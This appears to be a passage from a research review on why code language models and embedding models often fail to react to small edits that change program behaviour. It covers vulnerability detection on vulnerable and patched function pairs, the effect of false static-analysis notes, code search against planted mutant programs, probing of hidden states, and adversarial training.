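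In the earlier papers they reviewed, the best result for a model without special training was about 22%. In their own tests, Grok 4.3 scored up to 25% and the best open model up to 27%. Even these scores could be too high, because most of the pairs had been public for years and the models may have seen some of the patches during training.

One published system, by Wang and Huang (2026), did much better, getting 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. It uses several cooperating language models and first writes a "behavioural contract", a description of how the code should behave. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, no single model that sees only the function comes close to this result.

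### Can anyone tell from the function alone?

The models may fail because a function's code alone is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it fits the finding of Risse, Liu and Böhme that few functions in popular datasets can be classified without context from the rest of the program.

Liu and Gao tested models on flaws that are visible inside a single function, where missing context should matter less. They selected 187 PrimeVul pairs with functions of at most 150 lines and flaws such as out-of-bounds array accesses, uses of memory after its release and divisions by zero. Without any help, deepseek-chat flagged 45% of the vulnerable versions and about 27% of the patched ones. A DeepSeek model that reasons before answering flagged 78% of the vulnerable versions but cleared only 36% of the patched ones. The models did somewhat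 better than guessing but still failed on many functions, which suggests that missing context is not the main cause.

Supplying context helps, but it has not been enough so far. JitVul, a benchmark by Yildiz and colleagues (2025), tests language models and agents on code from whole repositories. GPT-4o got 1% of the benchmark's pairs right with a plain prompt and 19% in the best configuration.

A model might also rate the patched version as safer but still give both versions the same yes-or-no verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" before it wrote anything. If a model slightly favored the patched version, "yes" should have been more likely for the vulnerable one. This was true in 45–55% of pairs, about as often as by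 chance. Missing context may justify identical verdicts, but it does not explain why the models had no preference.

The models do seem to encode the difference internally. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to pick out the vulnerable version. For a typical model, the probe was right in 78% of the pairs whose two versions were almost the same length, compared with 64% for a similar classifier that only counted words in the code. But the probe mostly responded to code that the patch had added. Where a patch had removed code, it was right only 55% of the time, so it may have learned what patches usually look like rather than what makes a function safe.

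The same problem complicates a much better result from *TREAT*, which gave models both versions of a function at once. GPT-4.1 labelled both correctly in 90.8% of pairs and GPT-5 in 80.3%, although GPT-4.1 was right about only 60% of functions when given one at a time. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, so a model that assumed one version was vulnerable and chose the shorter would do nearly as well as GPT-4.1 without understanding the flaw. The result therefore doesn't prove that the code contains enough information to identify it.

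Missing context probably accounts for some of the unchanged verdicts, but nobody knows how many. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well human experts judge their pairs, so there is no realistic upper limit to compare the models with. They suggest building a test from pairs that a reader can judge correctly from the function alone.

### When a tool vouches for the code

A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, could supply some of the missing information. In October 2026, Liu and Gao studied how language models use notes from such a program. They built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and the checks that are missing. They had 11 model configurations audit the same functions with true notes, false notes or no notes, for a total of 16,572 audits.

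Complete and correct notes raised accuracy by only two points for the two configurations that received them, which could be chance. False notes had a larger effect, but mainly when they made the code sound safe. In the GPAC example, one false assurance was that line 12 checks that pps_id is not negative, but that line contains only "return -1". deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes about the same operations and 64% with false assurances. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the share fell by 19 points each.

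False alarms (claims that a patched function still lacked its check) never significantly lowered accuracy. With deepseek-chat, they raised the share of patched functions the model labeled not vulnerable from 67% to 79%. The alarms seem to have led the model to look for the check and find it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

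Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

The shift from false assurances is measured on vulnerable functions, and the shift from false warnings is measured on patched ones. If false notes merely made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal. In a follow-up on seven more models, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, the shift from assurances was larger by 0.16 on average, and it was larger in six of the seven models.

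When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The assurances were therefore not much harder to refute, even though refuting one requires establishing that a check is absent. The model could usually find the error but did not check for it during the audit. Adding this verification as a separate step, and showing the model which notes the code contradicted, raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the prompt did not reliably help.

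A true report can become false when the code is edited. Suppose an analyser examines the patched GPAC function and records that pps_id cannot be negative. If someone later removes the comparison with zero and the auditing system reuses the old report, the model may wrongly judge the function safe, both because the code looks almost the same as before and because the report still rules out a negative pps_id.

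### The cost of an unchanged verdict

If a detector still flags fixed code, a programmer cannot use it to check whether her fix worked. GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of the patched functions in the 1,000-pair test, so a programmer who reruns it after a repair will usually see another warning. She may go on changing code that is already correct, or learn to ignore the detector. Ding and colleagues point out that too many false alarms can lead developers to overlook real flaws.

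A detector that labels both versions safe won't catch the flaw if it returns, for example because a programmer deletes a check that looks unnecessary or restores an old copy of a file. Qwen3 Coder labeled both versions safe in 45% of pairs, and the fine-tuned StarCoder2 did so in 88%. For those functions, an automatic review that relied on the detector would approve removing the fix.

Changing a detector's threshold for flagging code mostly trades missed vulnerabilities for false alarms, since two versions with nearly the same score tend to fall on the same side of any threshold. Ding and colleagues measured the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 90%. On the full PrimeVul test set, with 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, it would find about 72 vulnerable functions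 and raise up to 126 false alarms.

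## Code search that ranks broken code beside correct code

Code search should be an easier test than vulnerability detection of whether a code model reacts to small edits. A vulnerability detector has to put two nearly identical functions on opposite sides of a threshold, while a search system ranks them correctly if it scores the correct version even slightly higher than the broken one.

### How search by embedding works

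Suppose a programmer wants a function that tests whether a number is prime. Before anyone searches, an embedding model turns every function in the collection into a vector, usually a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. When the programmer types a description, the model turns it into a vector q of the same length. For each function's vector c, the system then computes the cosine similarity

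cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

where q · c is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system lists the functions from the highest similarity to the lowest.

Searching code with embeddings is fast because the model processes each function only once. Comparing N pieces of code with each other takes N(N − 1)/2 runs of a model that reads two pieces at a time, but only N runs of an embedding model (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*). For 10,000 functions, that is about 50 million runs versus 10,000. Coding agents such as SWE-agent and OpenHands use code search to find the right files before they edit anything (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Retrieval*).

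If someone negates the condition in `is_prime`, the query's vector doesn't change, and the function's vector moves only slightly because nearly all of its text is the same. Even a small move is enough to rank the broken version below the correct one, as long as it takes the function's vector farther from the query's.

### Planting broken copies

In September 2026, Kapoor and Khan published ExecRetrieval, a benchmark that tests whether code search can distinguish working programs from broken ones. It contains 939 Python tasks from ten fields, including geometry, dates and string processing. Each task has a description, one correct program, a set of tests (usually seven to ten) and up to four mutants of the correct program. All 4,694 programs go into one pool, and the search system has to find a working program for each description.

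Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the function names and descriptions, and GPT-5.4 wrote almost all of the programs, tests and mutants. The prompt allowed only one targeted edit per mutant. For example, one description is of a function that returns the smallest power of two greater than or equal to a given positive integer. One of its four mutants deletes the opening check for n < 2, another changes that check to n <= 2, a third subtracts 2 instead of 1 in an early step, and the fourth returns n − 1 instead of n + 1.

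Kapoor and Khan ran every program in a separate process. All the correct programs passed all their tests, and every mutant failed at least one. They also checked that no program in the pool defined a function that another task's tests could call by mistake. The earlier Claude models, when asked for broken programs, produced working ones in 127 of 400 attempts. In 40 of those cases, the model wrote in its note on the bug that the code was actually correct. Nearly all of these failures occurred when the prompt let the model write a different algorithm instead of making one edit. With the stricter prompt, only 3 of GPT-5.4's first 4,112 mutants passed their tests.

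The tests can be stricter than the description. In the power-of-two task, the mutant without the opening check seems to fail only for zero and negative numbers, which the description excludes. A search system that ranks this mutant first has arguably made no mistake. Mutants with a deleted check make up 9% of the total, so these cases cannot explain much of the result.

### The right topic and the wrong program

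Kapoor and Khan tested 23 configurations of embedding models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and others, along with BM25, an older method that scores programs by the words they share with the query. The table shows how often the first results included at least one program that passed the tests. The last row gives the expected score of a system that always finds the five near-identical programs but puts them in random order.

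| System | First result | First three | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 33.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 32.9% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Embed | 22.4% | 79.5% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.4% | 78.4% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 11.3% | 70.1% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| BM25 | 5.8% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
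| Random order | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score for the first ten results shows only that the best systems find the right topic, because ten places are enough for the correct program and all four of its mutants. The systems are much worse at choosing the correct program within that topic. Gemini Embedding 2 put a failing program first for 628 queries, and in 624 of them that program was a mutant of the correct one. It scored the correct program below at least one of its mutants in 67% of queries, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 78%. For both models, the median gap between the correct program and its highest-scoring mutant was only 0.002.

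Eighteen of the 23 configurations put a working program first less than 20% of the time, which is worse than random order. This could happen even if the models don't systematically score broken code higher. Each mutant is a slightly altered copy of the correct program, so its vector lies near the correct program's vector. If each edit is equally likely to move the vector towards the query or away from it, independently of the others, the correct program comes first only when all four edits move their vectors away. The probability of that is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The correct program is among the first three in 11 of the 16 possible cases, or 69%. OpenAI's model is close to both figures, at 11% and 70%. For a model like this, whether an edit raises or lowers a program's score has little to do with whether it breaks the program.

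Comparing the correct program with one mutant at a time avoids this complication, because chance is then 50%. Kapoor and Khan repeated the test with fewer mutants in the pool, averaging over every possible choice of which to keep. The table shows how often the first result worked.

| System | No mutants | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
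| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |

The search was almost perfect without mutants. A single mutant made the best systems wrong about 30% of the time, so the low scores do not depend on having four mutants in the pool. The leading models recognised the working program more often than they would by chance, but not by much. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was not significantly better than the 4-billion-parameter version.

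### Results by type of bug

Across all 23 configurations, a mutant scored at least as high as the correct program 44.3% of the time. Among the six types of bug, the rate was highest for changed comparisons, at 48.0%, and lowest for deleted checks, at 39.3%. For the other four types (wrong operators, swapped arguments and two kinds of off-by-one error), it was between 42.8% and 47.0%.

The size of the edit made little difference to the rate, which was 43% for single-character edits, 47% or 48% for edits of 6 to 20 characters, and about 40% for longer ones, many of which deleted a check. Kapoor and Khan also tested four of the smaller models on functions with several mutations combined. Functions with one bug scored at least as high as the correct version in 49.0% of comparisons, and functions with four bugs did so in 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

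Four bugs were no easier to detect than one, so the models can't be failing only because a one-character edit moves the vector too little. The direction of the move must also contribute. Edits that preserve behaviour move the vectors too, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Latent Space* that models equally good at search can differ greatly in how far these edits move their vectors.

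### How often the choice arises

Kapoor and Khan stress that all their figures apply only when the pool contains a near-copy of the correct program, and nobody has measured how often real collections do. They list several likely cases. A coding agent may store its failed attempts next to the one that worked. An index of a project's history contains functions from before and after each fix. Programmers also copy a function to another file and later correct only one of the copies. A study of copied code that Kapoor and Khan cite found such inconsistent changes in about half of the groups of copies.

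The mutants are also artificial, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to rank. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 search methods on real bugs, including 467 from Java projects in the Defects4J collection and 4,378 security flaws from CVEFixes. It measured how often each method ranked the fixed version above the faulty one, where chance is again 50%. Most methods did so between 55% and 70% of the time on both collections. The best, Voyage-code-3, reached 68% on Defects4J and 70% on CVEFixes, about the same as the leading models achieved against a single mutant.

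Even these scores may be inflated. A language model wrote the search queries by summarising the fixed versions, so a query may contain words that appear in the fixed version but not in the faulty one. BM25, which only matches words, scored 65% on Defects4J, and only four of the other 22 methods did better. When Geng and colleagues told the models that accept instructions to prefer low-quality code, the rankings hardly changed.

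### How close the vectors are before and after a patch

Comparing the vectors of two versions of a function is a more direct way to look for insensitivity. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (April 2026), Farhad and Dass did this for 3,789 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul.

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Median |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.9998 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.9995 |
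| CodeT5, 770 million parameters | 0.9867 | 0.9979 |
| CodeT5, 220 million parameters | 0.9834 | 0.9978 |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.9929 |

A similarity of 0.9988 corresponds to an angle of less than three degrees, but this does not show that the models have lost the difference between the versions. Farhad and Dass say that the high similarity is no sign of a weak model, because most patches change very little. The two versions still do nearly the same job, and a model that placed them far apart would be of little use for finding related code.

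Cosine similarity scores are also misleading because the vectors of many language models all lie in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated inputs score high. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) reports this for CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and Code Llama, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) calls raw cosine similarity unreliable for this reason. A score of 0.99 means little without knowing the typical score for two unrelated functions.

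Finally, even a small difference between two programs' vectors can help show whether the programs behave differently. Cosine similarity combines all the numbers in a vector in a fixed way, whereas a trained classifier can learn which of them matter. Shu and colleagues left the embedding models unchanged and trained a small classifier on their vectors to decide whether a mutant was equivalent to the original program. The best F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were 82% for Java and 75% for C. The training and test mutants came from the same few programs, 19 in Java and 18 in C, so the classifier may do worse on new code. With CodeBERT's vectors, it scored only 45% for C, the same as if it had labelled every mutant equivalent.

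Something similar happens with text. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tests whether embeddings capture the relations between physical measurements. A trained linear model ranked pairs more accurately than cosine similarity did, raising accuracy from 68% to 74% for one embedding model but by only 1.5 points on average. The vectors therefore contain some information that doesn't affect their cosine similarity, though perhaps not much.

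Farhad and Dass use the similarity as one part of a score that selects patched functions for a second inspection. Of the functions with high scores, 61% drew a warning from at least one conventional analysis tool. But a complete one-line fix leaves the vectors as close together as an inadequate one does, so an inspector cannot tell from closeness alone whether the fix is complete.

ExecRetrieval is better evidence of insensitivity than these similarities because it tests the order of the results. An ordinary search system sorts by cosine similarity, so information that does not change the cosine has no effect on which results the programmer sees first.

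### Search as a first stage

Kapoor and Khan accept that an embedding should be expected to reduce a large collection to a few candidates for slower methods to examine, not to verify programs. They describe their results as a measure of how much work the search leaves to later stages. The best systems always had a working program in the first ten results, so running the tests on all ten would have found it every time.

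This depends on how many results the system passes on. If it passes on only three, Gemini Embedding 2 leaves out the working program in 18% of queries, and no later stage can recover it. It also depends on having tests. A programmer who searches for a function usually has a description but no tests, and Geng and colleagues point out that writing them can require laborious human judgement about what the right output is.

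Many systems use a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate and sorts the candidates again. Xue and colleagues tested this on programming contest problems, with a pool of solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bugs in the wrong solutions were the models' own mistakes, not planted ones. For all eleven embedding models, a failed solution ranked highest in more than 55% of the queries where both a correct and a failed solution to the problem reached the first ten results. The pool held more than twice as many failed solutions as correct ones, so many failed solutions would have ranked highest by chance.

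Xue and colleagues then used four publicly available rerankers to reorder the first 128 results. None improved the search for code from a description, and the worst lowered the score by 8.3%. A reranker they trained partly on failed solutions did improve it. Li and colleagues similarly improved embeddings by training them on programs that look alike but do different things. A search system could also rank candidates by a language model's internal representations, which differ between correct and incorrect code, according to *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025).

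Often the next stage is just a language model that writes new code based on the search results. That model then has to detect the bug, which models often failed to do when they summarised or completed an edited function.

A later stage also can't pick the correct program if the collection contains only the broken version. The search system will still rank the broken version first, with almost the same score the correct one would have received, so a user can't tell from the score that the function does not work.

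## Why models fail to react

If a programmer changes == to != in is_prime and a code model's answer stays the same, the change got lost somewhere between the input and the answer. Where it got lost matters for fixing the fault, because a model that cannot tell the two versions apart needs different training from one that can but doesn't use the difference in its answer.

### Where a change can get lost

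A language model turns each token of the code into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates it in each layer. It then uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and writes one of them. The effect of an edit can be lost at any of these steps.

| What happened | Hidden states | Probabilities of the answers | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
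| The model never represented the change | No usable difference | No reliable shift | Same |
| The model represented the change but did not use it | Usable difference | No reliable shift | Same |
| The answer format hid the change | Usable difference | Shift in the right direction | Same |

A detector might lower the probability of "vulnerable" from 90% to 70% after a fix, but if it has to answer in one word, it will still write "vulnerable".

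Comparing the probabilities before and after the edit shows whether the format causes the failure. To find out whether the hidden states contain the difference, researchers train a linear probe on them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, since the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Nearly identical embeddings do not prove this either, because the model may be able to use even a tiny difference.

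### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that usually accompanies the correct answer but does not determine it. In code, the names, comments and shape of a function are shortcuts. The summariser that describes the negated is_prime as a test for primes relies on shortcuts such as the loop and the remainder operation.

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, looked for the code that determines the predictions of code2vec and code2seq, early networks that guess method names. They deleted as much of each Java method as they could without changing the network's prediction. The remaining code, which they call a seed, almost always had no more than two statements and on average contained 18% to 24% of the method's tokens.

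Two of Wang and Wang's examples are methods named saveBitmapToFile. Both call compress, which writes the image to the file, but neither seed includes that call. code2seq still predicted the right name from lines that close a file or display a message, together with the class name Bitmap in the method's header. Changing Bitmap to Image changed the prediction. Wang and Wang could also surround a seed with unrelated loops and statements, typically in more than 200 different ways, and get the same name. Their search kept only edits that did not change the prediction, so it shows how much of the code can change without affecting the prediction, but not how often an arbitrary edit would have no effect.

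Names and comments also mislead large language models. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predict the outputs of Python programs without reasoning first. Comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and misleading print statements by 13.3. Replacing the names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on programs that people had written, but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where the functions already have generic names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) also reports that models predict what programs do less accurately when names are removed, even though names have no effect on execution.

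Shen and colleagues found that misleading names in code can hurt a model's accuracy even when missing names don't. They asked models to choose between the correct description of a function and the description of an unrelated one. With the original names, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and it did equally well when placeholders such as var0 replaced them. When the names were borrowed from the unrelated function, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model could evidently identify most of these functions from the rest of the code, but the misleading names sometimes led it to choose the wrong description.

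Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable that could be determined from the surrounding lines, and renaming the variable raised or lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

Code summaries are usually scored by their overlap with reference summaries, which does little to expose shortcuts. When Shen and colleagues shuffled half of the tokens in each function, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 18.8 to 17.8, so a single wrong operator would hardly change the score.

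Most of these experiments change the shortcut but not the program's behaviour, so they measure oversensitivity. An edit that changes behaviour usually leaves the shortcut intact. For example, negating the condition in is_prime keeps the name, the loop and the remainder operation, so a model that relies on them will keep its answer. Relying on shortcuts can therefore cause both oversensitivity and insensitivity, which may be why renaming variables changed about as many predicted outputs in EMPICA as negating a condition did.

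### What the training loss rewards

Jacobsen and colleagues explain why training leaves shortcuts in place. Image classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training example is

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y of the input x. The loss falls as the network gets better at predicting the training labels, whatever properties of the input it uses to do so.

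Because their network can run backwards, its internal numbers preserve everything in the image. Jacobsen and colleagues divide these numbers into z_s, which determines the predicted label, and z_n, which the classifier ignores. The mutual information I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about the label. By a standard rule,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The left side is all the information the image carries about its label. The right side splits this into the part z_s provides and the part z_n adds once z_s is known. Training increases I(y; z_s). Once z_s is enough to determine every training label, the last term is zero and the loss does not push the network to use z_n, even if z_n alone would also be enough.

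The same reasoning applies to the summariser that writes "checks whether a number is prime". Suppose that every training function with a loop, a remainder and a True or False result really does test for primes. Then

I(summary; operator | loop, remainder, True or False) = 0

and reading the operator cannot lower the loss. It would help only if the training data included functions like the negated is_prime, with correct summaries.

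Jacobsen and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits. They added a single pixel to each training image, whose position revealed the digit, and added none to the test images. A standard network made no errors on the training images but mislabelled 74% of the test images, although the digits were just as legible. Their own invertible network mislabelled 57%.

They then changed the loss by adding a second classifier that tried to predict the label from z_n. The network was trained to make this classifier fail, which pushed the information about the label into z_s. They prove that if z_n reveals nothing about the label, z_s will be as informative about it on the altered images as the whole image was in training. The proof assumes that the alteration does not make z_n more informative, and that z_s reveals no more about the label in combination with z_n than on its own. In practice,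 the new loss reduced the error from 57% to 35%. The ordinary loss was therefore part of the problem, but changing it did not remove all the errors.

The argument also does not predict which feature a network will learn. The loss is the same whether the network uses the pixel or the digit, so something else, such as the network's design, must determine which one it learns.

Large language models first learn by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. Their loss is

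−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In next-token prediction, every token is a label, including the operator, and any feature that helps predict a later token lowers the loss. If a text shows is_prime and then the result of running it, a model that represents the function's operator can better predict that result. Next-token training therefore encourages a model to represent what code does, while training a classifier with one label per function may not.

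Some evidence suggests that language models can represent what a program does. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a small language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Linear probes could read the current and future states of a program's execution from the model's hidden states. But the paper also cites Troshin and Chirkova (2022), who found that the code models of their time represented syntax and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

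But the incentive disappears wherever the rest of the text already predicts what comes next. In is_prime, the line after the condition is "return False" with either operator. Published code rarely contains the negated version, so relying on the function's name rarely leads a model to a wrong prediction. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to represent the operator without teaching it to rely on the operator over the name when the two conflict.

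### Probing for broken code

If a model registers a bug, its hidden states should differ in some consistent way between working and broken programs. In August 2026, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for such a difference in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of correct programs and of incorrect ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

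v = mean h(correct) − mean h(incorrect)

The score of a new program x is how far its hidden state h(x) points in the direction of v:

s(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

A higher score should mean that the program is more likely to be correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues found v in two ways. One used failed attempts by language models, which can differ from the correct solution in every respect, and the other used mutants, which differ from it by a single edit. They made the mutants with 20 operators and kept only those that failed a test, which left 4,566 for HumanEval and 27,928 for BigCodeBench, a collection of tasks that use software libraries. They always tested v on tasks they had not used to find it.

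| Source of v | Task | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | Tell the correct program from its mutant | 83.3% | 71.6% | 50% |
| Mutants | Pick the correct program from four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% | 25% |
| Failed attempts | Pick the correct program from four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% | 25% |

The models' hidden states clearly register small edits that break a program, but not correctness in general, since the direction found with BigCodeBench mutants did worse than guessing on ordinary candidates for the same benchmark. The choice of layer was part of the problem. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose it using the benchmark's own candidates, the score rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. The direction may also partly measure how odd a program looks. Deleting a statement or returning None can leave code that no programmer would write, whereas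 a model's failed attempt usually looks normal.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the signal against harmless edits by having a language model rewrite the mutants without changing how they failed, for instance by renaming variables. With these versions included, the direction still picked out the correct program in 81.7% of cases on BigCodeBench and 71.1% on HumanEval. They rewrote only the broken programs, so the test does not show whether a harmless rewrite would make a correct program look broken.

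The results also depended on which tokens the hidden states came from. With v taken from failed attempts and a plain prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, using only the last token worked better.

Other probes may mostly detect how hard a task is. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained one probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-Coder-30B as it judged its own programs, and another on its hidden states before it had written any code. Each probe had a 0.89 chance of scoring a working program above a broken one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When both programs were written for the same task, the chances fell to 0.55 and 0.51. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports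 that even prompt length predicts success better than chance. Comparing a program with its own mutant avoids this problem, because the task is the same for both.

### From the hidden state to the answer

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) traced the difference between vulnerable and fixed code through all the stages in five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Wiryadi trained the probe on four types of security flaw and tested it on 147 real Python flaws of other types, each of which a developer had fixed by changing one function.

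| Where Wiryadi looked | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | Scored the vulnerable version higher in 61–67% of pairs |
| Probability of "yes", plain question | Higher for the vulnerable version in 34–50% |
| Probability of "yes", after step-by-step reasoning | Higher for the vulnerable version in 45–58% |
| Written verdict | Same word for both versions in 72–97% |

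Wiryadi concludes that the probabilities carry a signal that is lost in the written verdict. The probabilities do differ in ways the verdict hides, but with a plain question the difference pointed the right way no more often than chance, so a finer answer scale would not have helped much. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern in six open models. A probe of the hidden states could often identify the vulnerable version, but the probabilities of "yes" and "no" could not. In both studies, most of the loss seems to occur between the hidden states and the probabilities.

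This evidence is correlational, because a probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the flaw, such as the extra code that patches tend to add. Campos and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They looked for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict on a program, then copied its contents from one program's hidden state into another's to see whether the verdict changed accordingly. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model, it did 91–95% of the time.

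A predictor trained on the same six dimensions to tell whether the verdict was right scored 0.52–0.58 on programs in a language it had not seen in training. Guessing gives 0.5, and six dimensions chosen at random did just as well. A probe on the full hidden state reached 0.67, so this model's hidden state contained information about whether the verdict was right outside the dimensions that controlled the verdict. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, the part that controlled the verdict did predict whether it was right, at 0.70–0.75, so the separation does not hold in every model. The experiment also used independently written programs rather than versions of a program before and after an edit.

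*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) gives causal evidence that a model can use the information it represents. Switching off fewer than 0.2% of the neurons in one layer of a language model cut its ability to detect vulnerabilities by nearly half. But the experiment compared vulnerable code with safe code in general, and a feature that distinguishes the two may not respond to a one-line fix.

### Which explanation fits which model

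Code2vec and code2seq most likely failed to react because they never represented most changes. Wang and Wang could remove most of a method without affecting the prediction, although they did not examine the networks' internal values. Results for the small encoders that came next are mixed. Shu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise equivalent mutants from the encoders' vectors, and it worked for some encoders but not for CodeBERT on C programs. In code search, cosine similarity can also hide a difference that the vectors contain.

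The evidence suggests that open language models with roughly 7 to 33 billion parameters represent the change in the program but do not use it when producing their answers. This evidence is strongest for vulnerability detection and comes almost entirely from probes.

Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of the leading commercial models, so they have to infer from the answers why a model failed to react to an edit. GPT-4, for example, seemed to detect more edits when asked whether code matched its description than when asked for a summary. GPT-4 may have detected the other edits but left them out of its summaries, or it may have detected them only when prompted to check.

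Letting a model reason before it answers raises the same difficulty. Campos and colleagues found that about 1,100 tokens of reasoning raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b's verdicts from 62.4% to 67.8%, weighting working and broken programs equally. The gain could come from either of two effects, because the extra tokens give the model more room to express what it has already detected and more computation to detect it.

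A more direct test would take the part of a patched function's hidden state that a probe uses to tell it from the vulnerable version, and copy only that part into the vulnerable version's hidden state. If the verdict changed to "safe", the model could use that information, but the natural difference would be too weak to change its answer. If the verdict stayed the same, the probe would have found something that the model does not use for its verdict.

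## Whether training against adversarial examples makes insensitivity worse

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when someone edits the input slightly. It is the usual remedy for oversensitivity, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls it the primary defence for code models. The survey warns that it can lower accuracy on ordinary code or fail against new attacks. Another risk is that a model that learns to overlook harmless edits will also overlook edits that should change its answer. Researchers have found this side effect in image classifiers and language models, though not with every training method.

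### A limit that covers too much

For images, adversarial training usually sets a limit ε and treats every smaller change as harmless. It tries to minimise what Tramèr and colleagues call the robust error:

robust error = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + Δ) ≠ y) ]

Here x is an image with the correct label y, Δ is a change of size ‖Δ‖, and E is the average over all images. An image counts as an error if any change within the limit makes the classifier f give a label other than y. The label y stays fixed even if the change turns the image into a different digit.

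Whether this causes trouble depends on how one measures size. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O if, for every input x and any two others with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Every input with the same correct answer as x must be closer to x than any input with a different correct answer. If this fails for any x, the distance is misaligned.

Suppose it fails for some x, so that x₂ is at least as close to x as x₁ is. Any limit wide enough to include x₁ then also includes x₂, and training pushes the model to give x₂ the old answer, which is wrong. Preventing this requires a limit that excludes x₂, but that limit also excludes x₁, so the model may still change its answer on x₁ for no reason.

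Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new input correctly, because the input would be closest to the example of its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if two inputs get the same label and 1 otherwise.

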